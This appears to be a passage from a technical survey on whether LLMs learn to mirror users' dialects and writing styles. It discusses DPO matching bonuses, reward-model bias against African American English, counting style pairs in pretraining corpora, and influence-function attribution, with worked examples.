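Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, the log-ratio between any two models acts as an implicit reward that would turn one into the other, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt.

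Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the log-ratio divided by the number of tokens in the reply. Take a request in a variety, $x_v$, and its standard twin, $x_s$, and write one reply with features of the variety, $y_v$, and one without, $y_s$. The matching bonus is

$$MB = [\hat r(x_v, y_v) - \hat r(x_v, y_s)] - [\hat r(x_s, y_v) - \hat r(x_s, y_s)].$$

The first bracket is how much the update favored the matching reply for a user of the variety, and the second is the same quantity for a user of Standard English. The bonus is therefore the change in the association score during the training stage.

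Here is an invented example with a single word choice in each reply. The numbers in parentheses are log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "colour" after a British request | 26.9% (−1.0) | 1.8% (−4.0) |
| Chance of "colour" after an American request | 4.7% (−3.0) | 0.2% (−6.2) |
| Association with British spelling | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chance of "y'all" after an AAE request | 11.9% (−2.0) | 0.7% (−5.0) |
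| Chance of "y'all" after a standard request | 1.8% (−4.0) | 0.1% (−6.8) |
| Association with AAE | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The matching bonus is 0.2 for British spelling and −0.2 for AAE, but the replies after DPO use "color" and "you" nearly every time.

In Tülu-3-8B, DPO lowered the score for British spelling from 0.130 to 0.085, but the matching bonus was positive, at 0.009 nats per token. For AAE, the bonus was −0.018 nats per token. DPO's bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten lineages.

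The study's main result is that the bonus was larger for British and Australian spelling than for AAE and Singlish on the same requests. After adjustment for the length of the matching reply and how likely it was before DPO, this was true in all ten lineages, and the difference averaged 0.020 nats per token.

The adjustment matters most for OLMo-2-32B, where the unadjusted difference was −0.031. DPO greatly raised the probability of replies that this model had previously been unlikely to write. Dialect replies had been the least probable, so their probability rose most.

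The headline result calls for caution because the researchers added the analysis behind it after registering their plan. Their registered analysis showed a clearly positive effect in only two lineages, and its pooled estimate was 0.006 (95% interval −0.030 to 0.041). The headline comparison also has the same weakness as the rank correlation, because it compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary. DPO probably treats these features differently, but we don't know that prestige is the reason.

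SFT does this too. On OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted difference was 0.032 for SFT and 0.014 for DPO, though the SFT figure compares the finished stage with a base model. Reinforcement learning barely changed the bonus.

DPO's training data contain little direct signal about dialect. The study's detectors flagged AAE or Singlish features in only 0.81% of the preference prompts for OLMo-2-7B, and many of those were false positives. When a prompt did contain AAE, the preferred and rejected replies used AAE equally often in 87% of pairs. The model therefore probably learned how to treat dialect from preferences about other things, such as polish or thoroughness.

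### Preference pairs that reward matching

To test whether preference data can create matching, the researchers repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs. Each pair had a request in AAE or Singlish, a preferred reply in the same variety, and a rejected reply with the same text in Standard English. Control runs used the same requests with two replies in Standard English. The table shows matching on features of AAE and Singlish that did not appear in the added pairs.

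| Added pairs | Share of all pairs | With matching pairs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The researchers had predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of pairs, but they detected no rise at any dose they had registered. At 60,000 pairs, a dose they added later, all four training runs exceeded the control, by 0.023 to 0.090. In the ideal formula for DPO, even a mild preference among raters can produce a strong habit. Here, training on 20,000 pairs in which the matching reply was always preferred had almost no effect, so the formula is a poor guide to how much real training will change a model.

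At the largest dose, the model put AAE or Singlish features even into replies to users of Standard English, instead of matching the user's style. Its Singlish replies contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the user's message, while its AAE replies contained fewer than half as many. *DiaLLM* (2026) also finds that the training method that most increased a reward for dialect features did not make replies more recognizable as the intended dialect.

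*Answering in the User's Variety* then tried a more careful design called calibrated accommodation pairs. In half of the pairs, the preferred reply uses about as much dialect as the user's message, and the rejected reply is in Standard English. In another quarter, the preferred reply is the same, but the rejected one exaggerates the dialect. In the remaining quarter, the request is in Standard English, and the standard reply is preferred to the exaggerated one.

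Training on 60,000 calibrated pairs raised matching on unseen features by 0.173 over the control and added practically no dialect to replies to Standard English users. One-sided pairs built with the same software raised matching by 0.201, but they put 0.38 dialect features per 100 words into replies to Standard English users. Singlish replies also had ten times the user's density of features after training on the one-sided pairs, compared with 0.79 times for the calibrated pairs.

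The calibrated pairs met two of the five criteria the researchers had set beforehand: a gain in matching and no loss in following instructions. They failed on calibration, on tracking changes in how much dialect the user wrote, and on obeying explicit requests for Standard English. For instance, the AAE replies had only 17% of the user's dialect density. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain in matching was 0.017, just short of the required 0.02.

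In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model on matching replies and then ran DPO with the control pairs. The resulting model matched no more than the control did. Fine-tuning may have failed to teach the habit, or DPO may have removed it. Measuring the model between the two steps would distinguish these explanations.

### Reward models and dialect

In reinforcement learning, developers use reward models to score replies in place of human raters, so a reward model that gives a dialect lower scores can teach the assistant to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on existing prompts and replies, translated into AAE by rules. The translation lowered the models' agreement with the original human preferences by about 4 percentage points. After AAE prompts, all 17 gave standard replies higher average scores than AAE versions of the same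 replies.

Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models discourage mirroring. To check for a matching bonus, we can also compare the penalty for an AAE reply after an AAE prompt with the penalty after a standard prompt. For one model, the penalty was 0.85 standard deviations after the AAE prompt and 0.96 after the standard prompt. The penalty was smaller after the AAE prompt for 13 of the 17 models, the same for two and larger for two. The paper standardizes the two penalties separately, so small differences between them may not mean much. Still, most of the penalty applies whichever dialect the prompt uses, and matching may reduce it slightly. A model trained on these scores would move toward Standard English for everyone, as the open lineages do.

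Awkward machine translations may account for part of the penalty against AAE. When Mire and colleagues tested human-written AAE, mostly tweets, against standard versions, nine models scored the AAE higher and six scored the standard text higher. Tweets without a prompt don't represent an assistant's replies well, but the result makes it hard to separate the effect of AAE from the effect of the translation.

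*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reports that reward models' preferences between dialects are inconsistent. Ten models scored the same correct answer to a problem written in African American English (AAE) and to the same problem in standard English. On average, the answer scored higher after the standard version for algorithm problems, but higher after the AAE version for logic and planning problems. When words were scored in isolation, those such as "wanna" scored higher than words found only in the standard texts. But preference training compares replies to the same prompt, so a reward model can give every reply to an AAE prompt a lower score without changing which reply scores highest. The reversals between tasks may therefore have little effect on how an assistant writes.

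Language models are also used as judges, and their preferences could depend on whether they are given two texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated AAE tweets worse than their standard versions, and the gap grew when the models were shown both versions together, although some additional Llama models did not show this consistently. A judge choosing between two replies is also given both together, but the bias would affect training only when one reply contains more dialect than the other, which is rare in the preference data for OLMo 2.

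Some of the pressure toward standard replies may reflect what speakers want. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared a reply in the style of a user with one in a milder style intended for an assistant. They preferred the milder reply in 81% of cases and the user-like one in 4%. Some commented that features which sound natural from a user seem out of place in an assistant. These results don't show that speakers want replies with no dialect at all.

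A change that appears during preference training can also originate in pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Llama or Gemma, and had them score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The original models had the same leanings. The Llama and Gemma versions converged after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. The experiment tested values, not style, but a reward model could inherit a preference for polished prose in the same way. Comparing checkpoints therefore shows when a habit changed, but its cause may have been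 introduced earlier in training.

### What a base model reveals about pretraining text

If a base model matches the style of a request, post-training isn't necessary for matching. This conclusion is fairly secure for British spelling, since OLMo-2-7B scored 0.136 even with the bare request, but less secure for informality, where one framing gives strong matching and another almost none. A low score in one framing doesn't show that the pretraining text lacks the correlation, because the model may have treated the prompt as a kind of document in which the correlation is weak.

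A high style-matching score may come from midtraining instead of ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues report that the average math score of Olmo 3 7B rose from 23.5 after the main stage of pretraining to 59.8 after midtraining, which supplied less than 2% of the tokens. If so little text can raise math scores that much, it could also create or remove a habit of matching style.

The next step is to send the twin prompts to a checkpoint from the end of the main stage and to one from the end of midtraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which uses OLMo 2 checkpoints from these stages to study bias, reports that the developers made the 7B and 13B base models by merging the results of several midtraining runs, so no single run ends at the released model. Comparing the last checkpoint of one run with the SFT model would therefore measure the effect of merging as well as that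 of SFT.

Copying may also contribute to the base model's score of 0.171, because the study's filter misses single copied words such as "favourite". Counting only British spellings of words that weren't in the request would show how much of the score doesn't come from copying.

The low scores for AAE are just as ambiguous. Elle found that nine base models predicted problems written in AAE less well than the same problems in Standard English, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which suggests that they were trained on less AAE. A base model could fail to answer AAE in AAE because its corpus contains little AAE of any kind. Or the corpus could contain many AAE questions answered mostly in Standard English, in which case the model would be reproducing the pairing correctly. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the training documents.

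## How to look for the link in the training text

If a model learned to match styles from its training text, the style of one passage in that text should predict the style of the next. Checking this means counting how often each style follows another, which requires an open corpus such as Dolma, the pretraining text of the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B.

### Counting pairs

The basic procedure has four steps:

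1. Cut documents into pairs of neighboring passages, such as the two halves of an article or a question and its answer.
2. Label each passage for a style feature without looking at the other one.
3. Count how many pairs have the feature on both sides, on one side only, or on neither.
4. Shuffle the second passages among the pairs and count again.

Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), used this kind of count on Associated Press stories, cutting each in half and recording which words appeared in each half. In the stories from 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of 56% of those with it in the first half, and in 0.7% of the others. Topic explains this, since a story about hostages keeps mentioning them. For "Kennedy", the figures were 27% and 0.9%. "Except" is about as common as "Kennedy" but is a weak clue to a story's topic, and its figures were 4.9% and 1.6%. Even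 that smaller gap may not reflect style, because a longer story has more room for any word in both halves.

Pairs of questions and answers resemble a chatbot's exchanges more than two halves of a story by one author do, so they need their own table. Forum answers often quote the question, so the quoted text has to be removed first.

Suppose we have 1,000 such pairs and the feature is a contraction, such as "don't".

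| | Answer has a contraction | Answer has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question has a contraction | 265 | 185 | 450 |
| Question has none | 185 | 365 | 550 |

The conditional difference is the share of answers with a contraction after a question with one, minus the share after a question without one:

$$\frac{265}{450} - \frac{185}{550} \approx 0.589 - 0.336 \approx 0.25.$$

Shuffling the answers would leave about $450 \times 450 / 1000 = 202.5$ pairs with contractions on both sides, and the difference would be close to zero. If the pairs are independent, a shuffled difference would fall outside ±0.06 only about one time in twenty, so a difference of 0.25 is too large to be explained by chance.

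Labeling errors can shrink or inflate the measured difference. Suppose a detector labels 90% of passages correctly, whether or not they have the feature, and its errors on questions are unrelated to its errors on answers. The measured difference then falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Related errors can raise it instead. If a detector mistakes computer code for casual writing, every exchange with code in both the question and the answer counts as a stylistic match.

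### Splitting the count by source

The numbers in the table are what the two sources in the earlier contraction example would produce if each supplied 500 pairs. Separating them gives:

| | Both | Question only | Answer only | Neither | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 245 | 105 | 105 | 45 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 |
| Source B | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Together | 265 | 185 | 185 | 365 | 0.25 |

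Within each source, the question's style has no relation to the answer's. The whole correlation arises because source A has more contractions on both sides. In general, if $S$ and $R$ equal 1 when the question and the answer have the feature, and $Z$ is the source, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,R) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(S,R \mid Z)] + \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid Z],\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid Z]).$$

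The first term on the right is the average covariance within sources, and the second comes from differences between sources. Here they are 0 and 0.0625. Dividing their total by the variance of $S$, which is $0.45 \times 0.55$, gives the conditional difference of 0.25. One can also shuffle answers only within each source, which in this example would still leave about 265 pairs with contractions on both sides, the same as in the real data.

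Human conversation seems to contain both kinds of correlation. In *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011) compared 2.6 million real exchanges on Twitter with "fake turns" made by pairing tweets at random. They focused on 14 families of words, such as articles and negations. For every family, both tweets contained a word from that family more often in the real exchanges than in the fake ones. This may be simply because people who talk to each other write alike, so they also calculated a score for each of 2,200 pairs of users separately, using the measure Blevins later applied to ChatGPT. On average, the score showed matching for every family except second-person pronouns.

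This is the best evidence here that a correlation can exist within a source, but it has weaknesses. The study didn't control for length, which can create apparent matching, although Twitter's 140-character limit at the time left less room for this. Pairs of friends also change topic between conversations, which could account for some of the matching. Tweets are a small and unusual kind of text, so the result may not hold for the forums and help sites where most questions and answers in a web corpus would come from.

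It isn't obvious how finely to divide the sources. A large forum may have one board for professionals and another for teenagers, so a correlation within the site could still come from differences between its boards. Dividing by thread or by author removes more of these differences but leaves fewer pairs to compare, and a thread with only one pair contributes nothing. Some divisions also remove the effect we want to measure. If a casual question makes everyone in the thread write more casually, grouping threads by overall tone would hide that effect.

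A model may learn the association whether the question's style reveals the source or directly affects how people respond, because training rewards the model for predicting the answer and style helps with that in both cases. A correlation that disappears within sources is therefore not evidence against the pretraining explanation, and the latent-source account predicts it.

Whether the correlation exists within each source or only between sources matters when something other than the question's style reveals the source. If it exists only between sources, a model whose prompt identifies source A should predict a contraction in 70% of answers, however the question is written. If it also exists within source A, the question's style would still affect the prediction. This also matters for retraining, because shuffling answers within each website would leave the differences between websites in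 place.

### Using register labels

Web addresses show which site a page came from, and register labels group similar pages from different sites. The labels that Myntti and colleagues used come from the classifier in Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. The researchers trained it on 72,504 labeled documents in 16 languages, sorted into 25 registers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds, was 79%. No version scored much above 80% until the researchers removed documents with uncertain labels, which raised the score above 90%. They concluded that the registers themselves are ambiguous, so a better classifier might not help much.

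The labels show roughly what a web corpus contains. Besides the wikis, news and forums mentioned earlier, Myntti and colleagues found about 421 billion tokens of advertising and commercial text, 416 billion of opinion, 100 billion of instructions such as recipes, and 20 billion of lyrics and poems. They also found 306 billion tokens of machine translation, almost as much as forum text. If a program translated both a question and its answer, the two may share the program's typical wording, and the translation may have removed any difference in formality between the original writers.

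Myntti and colleagues used a less heavily cleaned version of the corpus because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. Developers often filter their pretraining text heavily, so a table made from a raw crawl may not describe the text that a model learned from.

The table of pairs needs a label for each part of a page, because a question and its answer on the same forum page would share a page-level label. *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation* (Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala, 2025) describes a program that labels parts of a page by cutting it wherever the predicted register changes. The program left 73.6% of about 38,000 English pages whole, which supports the GPT-3 guide's observation that documents rarely change style partway through. However, the researchers had first removed more than 8,000 pages with doubtful or missing labels,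 including between a quarter and a half of the pages in each group with mixed registers. The share of consistent pages on the open web is therefore probably lower.

On the pages that did change register, 19% of the transitions out of narrative passages, a register that includes news stories and blogs, led to discussion. Discussion also became much more common toward the end of pages, where readers leave comments. When a carefully edited article is followed by a comment like "lol no", the page pairs formal text with casual text. A model trained on many such pages could learn to expect a casual response to a formal passage rather than another formal one.

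These cuts are unsuitable for the count itself because they fall only where the register changes, so the pairs on either side of them leave out most neighbors that match. The program also passes the label "discussion" from a page to all its parts, which would make a forum question and its answer match automatically. A better method is to cut at fixed places, such as the boundary between two posts, and run a formality classifier on each side separately. Many web corpora have lost the page layout that shows where a post ends, so the pairs may have to come from forum archives that kept it.

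### Searching for exact wording

Exact-match search finds every place in a corpus where a phrase occurs. The search engine infini-gram does this by sorting all positions in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase such as "it'll just come out denser" are then adjacent in the sorted list, so the program can find and count them without reading the whole corpus.

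*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on infini-gram to connect a model's replies with its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data, each within a single sentence or line. It then keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the reply, favoring long ones with rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

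The tool is useful for checking where a fact or phrase might have come from, but poorly suited to style. Rare words usually indicate the subject, so a reply about dough will lead to documents about dough. The user's prompt affects only the order of the documents, through the words they share with it. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the matches as causes of the reply. A model could have learned a phrase from one document, or from thousands of others that express the same thing differently.

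Small changes in wording also defeat exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which often contained no changed names. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Exact search has the same problem with style, because two casual answers can have the same tone and sentence form without sharing a phrase.

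Exact search is more helpful for collecting examples of rare features, but the way one collects them can distort the count. For example, someone might search for a casual marker and keep every pair that contains it in the question or the answer. Applied to the table above, this would remove the 365 pairs with the feature in neither. All 185 remaining answers to questions without the feature would have it, compared with 59% of answers to questions with it, so the conditional difference would change from 0.25 to −0.41. To avoid this, one can select pairs by the question alone, some with the marker and some without, and only then look at the answers.

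### Sentence patterns and reused text

Two studies trace features of models' output to training text or web text. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) studied sentence form in an early one, *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of four to eight parts of speech, which they call syntactic templates. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template, although the only word they share is "a".

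The paper's abstract reports that 76% of templates in model-written text also appear in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. The main text gives nearly the same numbers, 75% and 34%, but describes the second group as randomly chosen sequences that aren't templates, so the comparison may not involve human writing.

Shaib and colleagues also checked only whether each template was among the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma, so a template could appear in the pretraining data and still not be counted. They chose templates that recur in OLMo's output, and patterns that recur in one collection of English are likely to be common in others. A model trained on entirely different English text might therefore score well above 34% too. Extracting templates from human writing in the same way would give a fairer baseline.

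The checkpoints provide better evidence that OLMo learned these templates in pretraining. Shaib and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity had fallen to about 200 for text that fit the templates and 500 for other sequences of the same length. OLMo had therefore learned to predict the templates long before post-training, although post-training could still have made it use them more.

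How often templates appear also depends on the kind of writing. About 97% of OLMo's summaries of film reviews contained a six-word template, compared with 46% of human ones. For reviews of medical evidence, a much more formulaic genre, the figures were 74% for OLMo and 83% for people. Each task used only one instruction, so these figures don't measure whether casual and formal requests produce different templates.

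In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for longer pieces of reused text in ordinary replies. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 3,696 everyday requests, such as one for a tutorial on changing a tire. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from the replies. Depending on the model, matching strings made up 7% to 15% of the text in the replies. Explanations overlapped with the web text at least three times as much as creative writing did.

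People who wrote stories, film reviews and explanations for the same tasks generally reused less text than the models, apart from a few who had plagiarized. Some of that gap could come from style, since the human explanations were forum posts, and a personal, chatty explanation probably contains fewer stock phrases than a tidy one. The models' overlap was nearly twice as high in news articles about events from before their training cutoff as in articles about later events, which suggests that they had memorized some of the text and hadn't just used common phrases.

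Both methods trace the style or wording of output without relating it to the style of the input. Shuffling the answers in the table of 1,000 pairs would leave every template and phrase in the corpus, so both methods would find the same number of matches. But the conditional difference would drop from 0.25 to zero, and a model trained on the shuffled text could not learn which answers go with which questions.

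Aerni and colleagues also discounted any text that a reply shared with its prompt. That makes sense for measuring memorization, but their purpose was far from measuring style matching. Shaib and colleagues came closer when they gave OLMo 50 tokens from a training document and let it continue. It reproduced the original sequence of parts of speech in 6.4% of cases and the exact words in 5.3%. However, a 50-token excerpt may identify one particular document, so this shows memory of that document more than a general response to its style.

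Researchers could test for an association by applying either method to twin prompts. For example, they could search the training text for the wording of replies to sloppy and careful bread questions, and check whether the wording of replies to the sloppy questions appears more often on forum pages. That would show which kind of text each reply resembles, but they would still need the table of pairs to know whether such pages answer sloppy questions casually.

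### Rare dialects, undisclosed corpora and chatbot text

Dialects are hard to count because they are rare in most collections. Suppose one question in 1,000 and one answer in 1,000 are in a given dialect. A million pairs would then contain about 1,000 questions in the dialect, but if the dialect of the answer were unrelated to that of the question, only about one of those questions would have an answer in the same dialect. The 1,000 questions might be enough to estimate how often the answers match, if a detector could find them. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of standard questions would produce about 10,000 false alarms, ten for every real example.

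One remedy is to collect pairs from communities where the dialect is common and have speakers check the labels. The result would apply to those communities, whose text may be a tiny part of the training text. Filtering can make that part even smaller. Myntti and colleagues note that developers sometimes select web text for its similarity to a reference corpus they consider good, and that such a corpus can be biased in language or demographics. A low matching score for a dialect could therefore reflect what a filter removed, even if its speakers usually answer one another in the dialect.

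Outsiders can't examine the training text of most commercial models. Aerni and colleagues used public web pages instead because none of the developers had disclosed their data. This works reasonably well for finding reused text, since missing matches only make the estimate too low. But a correlation measured on substitute text can be too high or too low. In the worked example, if source A supplied 90% of the pairs instead of half, the conditional difference would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, even though neither source had changed. Even with an open corpus, one has to weight each source by how often the model trained on it.

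Newer web crawls can also contain text written by chatbots, because people post chatbot answers on forums and share transcripts of whole conversations. A transcript that pairs a sloppy question with a polished answer brings the style one assistant learned in post-training into the next model's pretraining data. If such pages are common, a recent corpus could show a weaker correlation between question style and answer style than people's own writing would.

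Removing these pages one at a time is unreliable because AI-written text is hard to detect. Comparing pages by date is more useful. The web text that Aerni and colleagues searched ends in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Making one table from pages of that period and another from recent pages on the same sites would show whether the correlation has changed. A change wouldn't prove that chatbots caused it, because the people writing on those sites may have changed too. A recent model could have learned from the chatbots' text or from the people's.

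## How to trace the link to particular training documents

A table of pairs can show that casual questions tend to get casual answers in a corpus, but not which of those exchanges, if any, taught the model to do the same. Training-data attribution tries to find them by scoring each training document for its effect on some behavior of the model. The score usually estimates how that behavior would change if the developers removed the document and trained the model again. Nobody can retrain a model for each of several hundred million web pages, so researchers predict the outcome from a single trained model.

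### From removing a document to a formula

The standard prediction uses influence functions, which Hampel developed for statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive them as follows. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on document $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Suppose training on $n$ documents has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now give one document $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

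$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At the minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*),$$

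where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a reply, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$I(z, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

A positive score means that extra weight on the document would raise $\phi$. Removing the document should change $\phi$ by about $-I/n$.

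For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, its estimate of the share of sentences in a document that contain a contraction. Its loss on a document with share $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. If ten documents have an average share of 0.45, then $\theta^* = 0.45$. One of them has a share of 0.90. The Hessian is 1, the gradient for this document is $0.45 - 0.90 = -0.45$, and its influence on $\theta$ is 0.45. The formula predicts that removing it will lower $\theta$ by 0.045, to 0.405. The true value after removal is 0.40, the average of the other nine documents. The prediction is slightly off because the formula assumes that $\theta$ keeps changing at the same rate as at $\epsilon = 0$.

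The query gradient, $\nabla\phi$, is the direction in which moving the parameters raises $\phi$. The training gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, is the direction that makes the document harder to predict, so training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. The same training gradient moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where the loss curves steeply because many other documents depend on those parameters.

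The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers rarely train large models that far. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that such fixes move the score away from the effect of removing a document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) partly defends influence functions by deriving them from a document's effect through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss has a convenient shape.

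### Three approximations of the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters has $10^{16}$ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that replace it with something simpler.

| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian | What it leaves out | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim) | The identity matrix, so the score compares the two gradients directly | How firmly the rest of the corpus holds each parameter in place | None |
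| TrackStar | Average products of the gradients of training documents and queries | Any difference between these averages and the real curvature | One pass over the training gradients |
| K-FAC | The Fisher information matrix, built from two small matrices per layer | Interactions between layers, and any dependence between a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs | One pass over the training data |

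The Fisher information matrix is also an average of products of gradients, but the gradients are for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the tokens that came next in the corpus. In theory this makes K-FAC the most faithful of the three. A variant called EK-FAC corrects K-FAC with another pass over the data. In a check by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction raised the average share of relevant sentences among the top ten only from 55.9% to 56.1%, which hardly justifies the extra pass.

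In this comparison, all three methods compress the gradients with random projections and then divide each one by its length. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so a document can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar to trace facts. They found that documents resembling the template of their questions kept ranking highly, so TrackStar reduces the weight of gradient components that the queries share. If every query is a sloppy question with a casual reply, style is the main thing the queries share, and this correction may remove the signal the experimenter is looking for.

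Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. They read the highest-scoring documents and, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, concluded that the scores depended more on surface features than on meaning, although more abstract similarities appeared in larger models. Ruis and colleagues followed in 2024 with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. Both groups searched small samples of the pretraining text. Chang and colleagues later searched all 365 million passages used to train their 8-billion-parameter model, which required 87 terabytes of compressed gradients.

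### Choosing what to attribute

The choice of $\phi$ matters more than the choice of approximation. Most studies use the probability of a single output as $\phi$. For the sloppily written bread question, this would identify the documents that made "yep you can, it'll just come out denser" more likely, probably pages about dense bread and pages full of "yep" and "it'll". But these pages might raise the probability of the casual reply just as much after the carefully written question, in which case they don't explain the link between input style and output style.

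To find documents that do, one can set $\phi$ to the association score, which measures how much more the model favors the casual reply after the sloppy question than after its careful twin. That score adds and subtracts four log-probabilities, so a document's influence on it adds and subtracts four influences in the same way:

$$I(z, A) = [I(z, y_c \mid x_c) - I(z, y_s \mid x_c)] - [I(z, y_c \mid x_s) - I(z, y_s \mid x_s)].$$

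Here $I(z, y \mid x)$ is the influence of document $z$ on the log-probability per token of reply $y$ after question $x$. The subscripts $c$ and $s$ mark the casual and standard versions. The table gives invented influences for five documents, in arbitrary units.

| Document | Casual reply, sloppy question | Standard reply, sloppy question | Casual reply, careful question | Standard reply, careful question | Association score |
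|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual blog post about bread | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sloppy question about bread, casual answer | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Careful question about bread, casual answer | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 | −2 |
| Sloppy question about phones, casual answer | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Careful question about phones, careful answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Attributing only the casual reply would rank the blog post first, though the post has no effect on the association. It would also rank the careful question with a casual answer, which weakens the association, above the exchange about phones, which strengthens it most. The last document strengthens the association by making the standard reply more likely, mainly after the careful question. It contains no casual writing and doesn't affect the casual reply.

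The document has to include both the question and the answer, because scoring sentences separately would split up the pairing. The queries should cover many topics, so that documents about bread don't dominate the average. The experimenter should combine the four query gradients before dividing by the length, because the four separate cosines have different divisors and don't add up to the influence on the association score. The model should be a base model, because the formula assumes the parameters are at a minimum of the pretraining loss, and post-training moves them away from it.

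No published study appears to have attributed an association score of this kind to training documents. In the closest work, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attributed a model's preference for a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one. They measured this preference by the margin $m$ between the two log-probabilities and summarized many pairs by averaging the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss gives little weight to pairs on which the model already strongly prefers the grammatical sentence. An experimenter could adapt the method by replacing $m$ with the association score, but the loss would then emphasize the twins with the weakest association. To explain a strong association, the experimenter should average the score itself.

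*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to the subject, though it counts features of the data instead of calculating influence. It reports that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. A plausible source is the coding part of the post-training data, where elaborate wording is concentrated. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the post-training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. This links formal prompts to code instead of to a matching style, and the counts don't show whether the model would stop doing this if someone rewrote those prompts in plainer English.

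### A test with a known answer

Documents that resemble the query always look sensible, so we can't judge an attribution method by whether its top documents look sensible. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which documents mattered. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence that contained it from the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the first model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

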